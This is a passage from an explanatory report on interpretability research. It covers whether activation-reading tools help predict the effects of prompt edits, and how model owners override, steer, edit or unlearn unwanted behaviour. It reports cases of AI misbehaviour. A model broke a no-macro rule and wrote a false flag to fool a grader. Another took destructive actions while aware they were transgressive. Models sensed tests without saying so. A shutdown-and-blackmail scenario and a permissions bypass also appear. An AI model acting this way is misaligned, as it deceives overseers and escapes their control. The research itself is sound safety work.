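The agent and the judge are also Opus 4.6, so the judge could share the agent's blind spots.

In one investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that computes

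⌊*u* × max⌋ + min,

where *u* is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma said it lay between 2 and 9, and made this type of error in 26 of 30 answers. The agent tried these edits, among others:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error (approximate) |
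|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only max, to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only min, to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Keep the names, remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Keep the names, add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Keep the names, ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together had caused Gemma's error by suggesting the limits of a range. This fits the table well, since changing either name removes most of the error, and using another pair that suggests a range brings much of it back.

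The agent's interpretation of the last row is less convincing. The request for bugs halved the error rate, so it clearly mattered, whatever the reason. But because the error persisted, the agent counted the result as refuting the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug. The researchers expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured rates as ground truth.

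Even a correct explanation of this kind identifies only the trigger, not the internal mechanism or the training origin.

### Prediction as the test of an explanation

An explanation implies predictions, which researchers can check even when they cannot observe the true cause. For example, changing the names should prevent Gemma's error if the names misled it, but should make no difference if the error was a random slip in arithmetic. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* applied this standard to models' explanations of their own outputs. The explanations helped people predict news summaries, but there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

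To test the tools, the researchers turned CHIVE's experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured rate changed by at least 50 points in either direction, counted it as false if the rate changed by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. Each rate was based on 30 answers, so the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points. The wide gap between the two thresholds makes it unlikely that chance led to a true claim being labelled false. The false claims were also plausible, since each described an edit that the agent had chosen to try.

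Gemma's answers to 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. The researchers removed claims with vague causes, with edits that changed several things at once, or with results they could not reproduce. They also balanced the number of true and false claims. These steps left 1,294 claims.

The predictor was an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. In the other versions of the test, it could also take up to five readings of Gemma's activations with one of three tools: an activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues had found useful on planted behaviours; a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 strongest features at each chosen token; or a natural-language autoencoder. The predictor could not steer the model or edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result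 it had to predict.

### How a natural-language autoencoder works

An activation oracle has to be given a question, and the wording of the question can influence the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural-language autoencoder*, which doesn't need a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of features.

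It consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* in place of a token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* reads only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns from examples that pair each description with the correct output, *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so it becomes more likely to produce descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild *h* more accurately.

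Nothing in this objective requires *z* to be readable. When the researchers skipped a preparatory stage, some runs produced garbled text that still gave better and better reconstructions. They therefore begin by fine-tuning both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and add a penalty that helps to keep the text readable. They measure the result by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

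where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score means that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but individual sentences can still be false. For example, the verbaliser's description for a text about Korean historical records included a particular source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers checked these claims against the text, which they cannot do for claims about the model's unspoken reasoning.

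Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing game in which agents tried to find an objective planted in a model from the same project as the Marks game. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural-language autoencoder identified the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

### No tool beat the transcript

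The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the main test with predictors from OpenAI and Google:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
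| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

With Opus 4.8, the researchers also varied the number of readings and the number of tokens per reading. The tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The paper doesn't give the bounds of these intervals, but in a comparison of two other predictors on 1,497 claims, the interval extends about 0.02 either side of the estimate. If the intervals for the tools are similar, the tools could still improve the score by one or two hundredths, but not by a large amount.

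The result was the same when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B, when they had that model write out its reasoning first, and when they restored the claims they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. For Gemini, the two autoencoders actually made the results worse.

### Why the readings did not help

The readings almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever the link between them. The researchers checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 true claims. Only three of the claims (0.6 per cent) had descriptions stating that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Including descriptions of every token in the transcript, rather than just the tokens the predictor had chosen, raised the figure only to 1.2 per cent.

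Weaker clues were common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information already in the transcript.

Readings from the natural-language autoencoder led predictors to reverse their answers on 16 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

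One error shows how a plausible reading can mislead. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting for an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that token concerned famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor took that as the reason for the choice and wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. In an earlier run without the readings, the predictor had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

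Planted behaviours are easier for such tools to explain because the traces of narrow fine-tuning can include something missing from the prompt, such as a secret word. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is in the prompt, along with many other things that had no effect. An accurate description of the model's internals on one prompt could still fail to identify the cause, because it is an observation, and a causal claim is about what would happen if something were changed.

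Another possible explanation the researchers offer is that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case an investigator would need to study the weights or circuits. Or the information may be there, and better tools or training could extract it.

### Tools as a source of ideas

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The readings referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

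*Would this change your answer?* tested whether a language model could suggest the same cause without a reading. The researchers described the language switching and three other behaviours from the same work to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for five possible causes each time. For every behaviour, the tool's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. For the language switching, it was the first guess in nine of ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and three of ten by Opus 4.5.

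This weakens the case for the tools as a source of ideas. But the test is biased, because the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the answers and may have included the details that turned out to matter. A reading that favours one of five guesses can also save effort if each guess takes a lot of work to test.

### Why a claim about what a model "knew" implies a counterfactual

In system cards, developers use these tools on cases that are harder to check than Gemma's error. A blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?* quotes two claims from recent cards: that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", and that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. Neither claim mentions an edit to the prompt or a change in behaviour.

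Yet readers usually care about such a claim because of what it implies about other situations. The claim that a model saw the bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions without that belief. Also, a reading taken after the action may reflect recognition of what has happened rather than an intention that led to it.

The researchers accept that their test differs from this use. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post, one of them calls the test fair but says it doesn't cover the strongest case for interpretability, which concerns questions that are hard to answer with prompts alone. One such question is whether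 a model holds back from serious harm because it suspects a test, since it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone.

Those are good reasons not to dismiss the tools. But if a tool fails when researchers can check the answer, they have little reason to trust it when they can't. The post recommends treating causal claims based on readings as suggestive until an intervention supports them. It also notes that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with what someone could infer from the transcript alone. Three claims from 2026 show how much that comparison matters.

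### A false flag in Claude Mythos Preview

In a training task that prohibited macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A reader could see from the transcript alone that the line was false, and suspect that it was there to fool an automatic check.

The reading, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take from the model's system card, contained explicit references to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading it. None of this appeared in the model's written output, so the reading supports the suspicion more specifically than the transcript does. To establish that the model added the line because it represented a grader, someone would need to suppress that representation, or state in the prompt that nobody would check the script, and count how often the line still appeared.

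Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene in a simpler task with a different model, Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, and gave it a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. It always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always an even one with it. They then took the autoencoder's description at one token of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them,

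Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original),

became a steering vector. Adding it at that token produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected Opus 4.6's choice. It is only indirect support for the claim about Mythos Preview.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model is often aware of being evaluated and does not always say so. The best documented example of a reading that suggests such unstated awareness comes from Opus 4.6. In a simulated scenario, that model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The scenario looked contrived, but a reader could not tell from the transcript whether the model represented it that way. An autoencoder's description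 of the model's internals included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Anthropic found similar signs in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced a suspicion, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure the model's confidence, because the researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign.

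Interventions support this reading of the model's internals. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested made the signs more common, and steering it away made them less common. Making the prompts more realistic either reduced the signs or left them equally common.

People worry, however, that Opus 4.6 might have blackmailed a real engineer. Testing this requires steering the model to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, then measuring blackmail as well as taking the readings. According to the comment on the forum version of CHIVE, testing how much harmful behaviour depends on such suspicion is one of the main uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a description, provided the steering does not change something else that affects the behaviour.

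### Awareness of wrongdoing in Claude Mythos 5

According to the same card, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, which transcripts alone can show. Anthropic adds, from interpretability evidence, that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This avoids the problem of readings taken afterwards, but it doesn't show how the awareness affects the action. The awareness could restrain the model, have no effect, or make the action more likely. Only an intervention could distinguish these possibilities, and the card's summary mentions none for this claim.

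Some related evidence comes from the earlier Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that model's card, reports that steering with positive-emotion vectors increased destructive actions and steering with negative-emotion vectors reduced them. Internal states can therefore influence such actions, but these vectors represent emotions rather than wrongdoing, and the result came from a different model.

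### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers gave a model one of its own transcripts with a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such examples from investigations by Opus. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 from investigations it had run on itself, so this model could not have been learning from a stronger one.

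Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits in investigations they had not seen, including some built from a different source of conversations. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's on the same transcripts.

The training also carried over to a task it had not covered. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered. Afterwards, on moral disputes from Reddit, it answered yes in 82 per cent of cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict and in 9 per cent of cases in which it had not. On exam questions the rates were 83 and 53 per cent, so false alarms were still common. On the Reddit disputes, the larger model instead missed most real effects, answering yes in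 only 11 per cent of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict.

These gains do not seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and then did the same with data about Llama. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. A model that used private information about its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model could. An earlier study found such an advantage for this pair of models in the narrower task with hints, and the researchers are unsure why the results differ.

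Predicting the effect of one proposed edit has little practical use, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and count the results. Unprompted explanations of what caused a model's behaviour would be more valuable, but training models to give them had mixed results. On the questions with hints, the larger model's accuracy in reporting whether the hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, while the smaller model's did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

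Models without this training also struggle to identify what would change their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little to alter the prediction.

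## Changing each component: who can do it and whether the change holds

Once investigators have found a likely cause of an unwanted behaviour, how the model's owner can fix it depends on which components the owner controls. Whether the fix lasts depends on whether it removes the part of the system that produces the behaviour or only counteracts that part.

### Overrides and replacements

An *override* counteracts a disposition but leaves it in the weights. Added instructions, external classifiers and steering are all overrides. For example, xAI told Grok 4 to give its own analysis instead of Musk's views, and OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins. Fable's classifiers block some answers without changing the model's tendency to write them. Suppressing the political feature in Qwen, or a persona feature in a misaligned GPT-4o, changes the output only while the researcher keeps intervening.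 Renaming two parameters in a script mostly stopped Gemma's error, but only for that prompt.

A *replacement* removes or exchanges whatever carries the disposition. Detaching an adapter is the simplest example. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o by replacing the new weights with the old ones, and Goodfire repeated a stage of OLMo 2's training from a checkpoint from before the fault appeared.

The same kind of edit can be an override in one case and a replacement in another. If xAI's account is right, Grok's antisemitic posts depended on lines in its instructions, so deleting those lines removed a cause of the posts. Adding a line about Musk's views was an override, because it did not remove a cause.

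Further training is the hardest change to classify, because it alters the weights but may only suppress a disposition. AuditBench trained its models to stop admitting to planted behaviours, and the behaviours remained. When Perplexity trained R1 to answer censored questions, the answers changed, but answers alone cannot show whether the old disposition was gone.

An owner can test an instruction or a steering vector by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour returns. Further training leaves no separate part to remove, so the nearest equivalent is to train the model a little more on something else and measure the behaviour again.

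### What each kind of owner can reach

Some owners are customers who use a model through an API, some have downloaded the weights and run their own copy, and some developed the model and have its training data and rewards.

| Component | API customer | Holder of downloaded weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Can read and replace their own, but often cannot see the developer's | Can read and replace all of them | Can read and replace its own for every user |
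| External classifier | Can see that it acted if the API reports this, and can add a filter of their own | Usually receives none, but can build one | Can read its scores, move its threshold or retrain it |
| Adapter | Cannot inspect one, but may be able to order a fine-tuned model | Can train, inspect and detach one, unless the developer merged it | Can do the same, and can keep a copy before merging |
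| Weights | Cannot inspect them, and can replace them only by choosing another model | Can read activations, steer, edit and retrain | Can do the same, and can return to earlier checkpoints |
| Training data and rewards | Can supply their own for a fine-tune where the developer allows it | Can add new training, but rarely has the original data | Can examine and change them, which affects only later training |

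The customer's entry on classifiers is based on Anthropic's description of Fable's API, and the entries on fine-tuning are based on OpenAI's documentation. Other companies may let customers change more or less. OpenAI's *model optimization* guide describes how a customer uploads example answers and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, also defines a grader that scores the model's output. The customer therefore controls the data and rewards in the last stage of training, but not in the earlier stages.

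OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that is due on 23 October 2026.

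OpenAI's model retirement schedule limits how long a customer's fix can last. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but sometimes only about two weeks for a preview. It will remove the original GPT-5 from the API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A customer who has learned which phrases trigger a habit in GPT-5, and has written instructions to suppress it, will need to repeat the tests on the new model because its weights are different.

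People who hold downloaded weights have the opposite problem. Nobody can retire their copy, but the developer's later corrections do not reach it either.

### Does finding a behaviour tell you where to change it?

Finding where a model stores a fact or produces a behaviour may not show which weights to edit to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on simple facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found that knowing the location was almost no help in choosing where to edit.

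They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a method that Meng and colleagues had developed. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the answer.

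The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

*T* = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noisy)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noisy)).

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for instance, *T* would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

The researchers then edited the model to give a chosen false answer. Their main method, ROME, changes one table of weights in a layer's *MLP*, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the greatest possible rise. They repeated this for 652 facts at several layers.

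A layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well edits there would work, although the plan relied on edits working best where the effect was high. The correlation between the two was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

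One weakness of this test is that ROME averaged more than 96 per cent success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer explained much less of the variation in these experiments, 58.5 per cent on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

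They suggest that an edit to one layer's weights may outweigh what several other layers contribute, because the layers add to a running total. The edit can then override the original fact while that fact remains elsewhere in the network.

### When a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Researchers also often propose that some part of a model is responsible for a behaviour, edit that part, and take the change in behaviour as confirmation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where this reasoning fails.

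One study of truthfulness used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 *attention heads*, the parts that move information between tokens. Following earlier work, it selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, but adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the 16 selected heads had a special role in truthfulness.

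However, the steering vectors came from the same activations that the researchers had used to choose the heads, which may have favoured the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads then did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head. Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. The edits at five of these heads worked as well as the full edit, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

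The study covers one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that changing a behaviour by editing one location does not prove that the behaviour normally arises there. Researchers who want to claim that a behaviour arises at a particular location should also try equally well-optimised edits at other locations.

### Later work on where to edit

Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also measured whether the change lasted, and reached a more favourable view of localisation.

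They compared two ways of choosing which weights to change in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One, used by methods like causal tracing, chooses parts by their effect on the final output. The other chooses the MLPs that look up a fact before later parts turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

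Choosing which weights to edit by their effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Editing the lookup layers did better. Those edits held up better when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice, and when they retrained the edited model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. A plausible reason is that editing the later parts of the model blocks one way of expressing the fact, while the lookup layers still supply the fact so that the model can express it in other ways.

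This is good evidence that some kinds of localisation help, at least for facts. But the researchers needed detailed manual analysis to find the lookup layers, and nobody knows whether a habit such as flattery has a comparable lookup stage.

Another difficulty is that the relevant parts can move while the owner is changing the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The attention parts of the circuits shifted a great deal, and the MLP parts shifted less. In one comparison, the researchers tried to remove either biological knowledge or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. They updated every part of the model, only the parts in the located circuit, or the same number of parts chosen at random:

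| Parts updated | Biology: forgotten | Biology: other ability | Pattern skill: forgotten | Pattern skill: other ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

"Forgotten" is the error rate on the material the researchers wanted to remove, and "other ability" is accuracy on a separate set of science questions. Updating only some parts made the model forget more, but choosing parts at random gave most of that benefit. The located parts beat random ones by 2 points on biology and 0.3 points on the pattern skill.

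The located parts had a small advantage on knowledge tasks, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling localisation's apparent success there an illusion. Their explanation for that success is that knowledge depends more on MLPs, which stay relatively stable, so a map of the model made before training remains roughly accurate. In a preliminary experiment on arithmetic, they instead updated the parts that had mattered *after* an ordinary fine-tune, and this worked considerably better. However, an owner would have to run the whole fine-tune first to identify those parts.

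### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Owners can also try an override without knowing which weights are responsible. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared instructions, steering and fine-tuning on the same tasks. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights had to answer ordinary requests while expressing a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each set contained 500 concepts.

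Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (*C*), how relevant it was to the request (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

*O* = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the request gets nothing, so a method can't do well just by steering very hard.

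Prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive, although one method that learned its steering direction from labelled examples came close to fine-tuning and prompting. For detecting a concept in a text, methods that read the activations did best, including one that simply takes the difference between two averages. A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it is a poor way to control it.

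Later studies have narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse-autoencoder features could come close to fine-tuning with an adapter on the same benchmark if researchers used labelled data to select and label the features. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from picking the wrong features.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines why prompts work better than steering. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas much ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate this uneven effect. It beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

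How well steering works also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the finer ones, while prompting worked about equally well at all three.

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran on 23 methods with the same two Gemma models. AxBench checked only relevance and fluency for side effects. SteerScope also checks knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. For each measure *M*, arranged so that higher is better, the side effect at steering strength α is

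Δ*M*(α) = *M*(unsteered) − *M*(steered at α).

No steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more damage overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer of the larger model, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. This loss is compatible with the method's good result on AxBench, because AxBench leaves out most of those measures. The ranking depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, so an owner who cares mainly about mathematics, for example, could rank the methods differently.

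Interventions built with English data were also tested on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steered models often still expressed the concept, but the side effects tended to get worse, especially the loss of relevance and fluency. An owner who tests an intervention in only one language could miss this damage.

These results are encouraging for API customers, whose main tool is the prompt. But the benchmarks test how well a concept can be added to a model's output, whereas the owner of a faulty model usually wants to remove something. Both main benchmarks also use small models from 2024. The rankings are therefore a reason to try an instruction first, but only weak evidence that an instruction will suppress an established behaviour.

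### Persona vectors

Steering can also target a character trait, which is closer to the problem of a model that has started to flatter its users. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce contrasting groups of activations, and the vector *v* is the difference between their averages, as usual.

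Steering against *v* suppresses the trait. An owner can use this to correct an unwanted change in character after fine-tuning, without retraining the model. The owner can instead track how far the model's activations move along *v*, as a warning that the trait is getting stronger.

Suppressing the trait after training leaves the weights unchanged, so the trait can return in full when the steering stops. Developers can also try to prevent the model from acquiring the trait by adding the vector *v* while it trains on data that would teach it the trait. Because the activations already point in that direction, the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developers remove the vector when training ends.

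Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment is related evidence that timing matters, although he removed directions instead of adding one. Removing them during training worked far better than removing them afterwards, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. That would be a serious drawback for a developer who wanted to keep the rest of what the data taught.

Correcting a model after training may also harm its general abilities. SteerScope includes steering by a difference of averages, the calculation that produces a persona vector. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grow with the strength of the intervention. They tested concepts rather than character traits, so their figures may not apply to traits. An owner should at least measure the model's other abilities at the strength that suppresses the trait.

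### Whether trained-out behaviour comes back

Changes to the weights seem more permanent than instructions or steering, but they can also wear off. Most of the direct evidence comes from *unlearning*, in which researchers train a model to lose particular knowledge. The usual tests check only whether the model still gives the unwanted answer, so a model could pass either by losing the knowledge or by learning not to express it.

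In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by building models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then used several methods to erase the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

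The researchers measured whether each method had changed the right weights. As in the CHIVE tests, the score was AUROC, here for how well signs of targeted change distinguished the right weights from the others, so guessing would again score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three existing methods scored 0.515, only slightly above chance. A fourth method, which the researchers had given the addresses' locations, scored 0.915.

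Judged only by the models' answers, the best existing method looked almost as good as the informed one. The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on details of other people and then asked repeatedly about the people whose details had been erased. The two methods that search for relevant parts of the network before editing let a large share of the erased addresses return. The best existing method let fewer return, and the informed method let the fewest return.

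Editing the right weights was not always better. For phone numbers and driving-licence numbers, changes made by the best existing method held up under further training as well as those made by the informed method. Boglioni and colleagues also placed the knowledge in the weights artificially, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such separate places.

Even so, their results and those of Guo and colleagues help explain the earlier findings. Hase and colleagues found that an owner can often change an answer by editing weights in many different places. Editing the weights that hold the information seems to matter more for whether the change lasts.

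The model itself also affects how much knowledge an owner can remove without damaging the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. With all three methods, models that represented different subjects more separately lost less of their other knowledge for a given amount of forgetting.

Facts are easier to count than habits, so these results may not apply directly to refusals or flattery. The thinner evidence on habits also suggests caution. When OpenAI's researchers corrected a misaligned GPT-4o with good health advice, the general misalignment almost disappeared, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than one corrected with secure code. In another experiment, a penalty during training kept a model's misalignment narrow, but the misalignment became general when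 the researchers continued training without the penalty.

An owner can check whether a behaviour has returned by keeping the prompts that first revealed it, recording how often they produced it, and rerunning the prompts after every change to the instructions, weights or supplier's model. Some of the prompts should be rephrased or translated, since an edit that works for the original wording can fail for another.

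Developers can also plan for removal before training begins. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights or modules, so that the developer would not have to search for it later.
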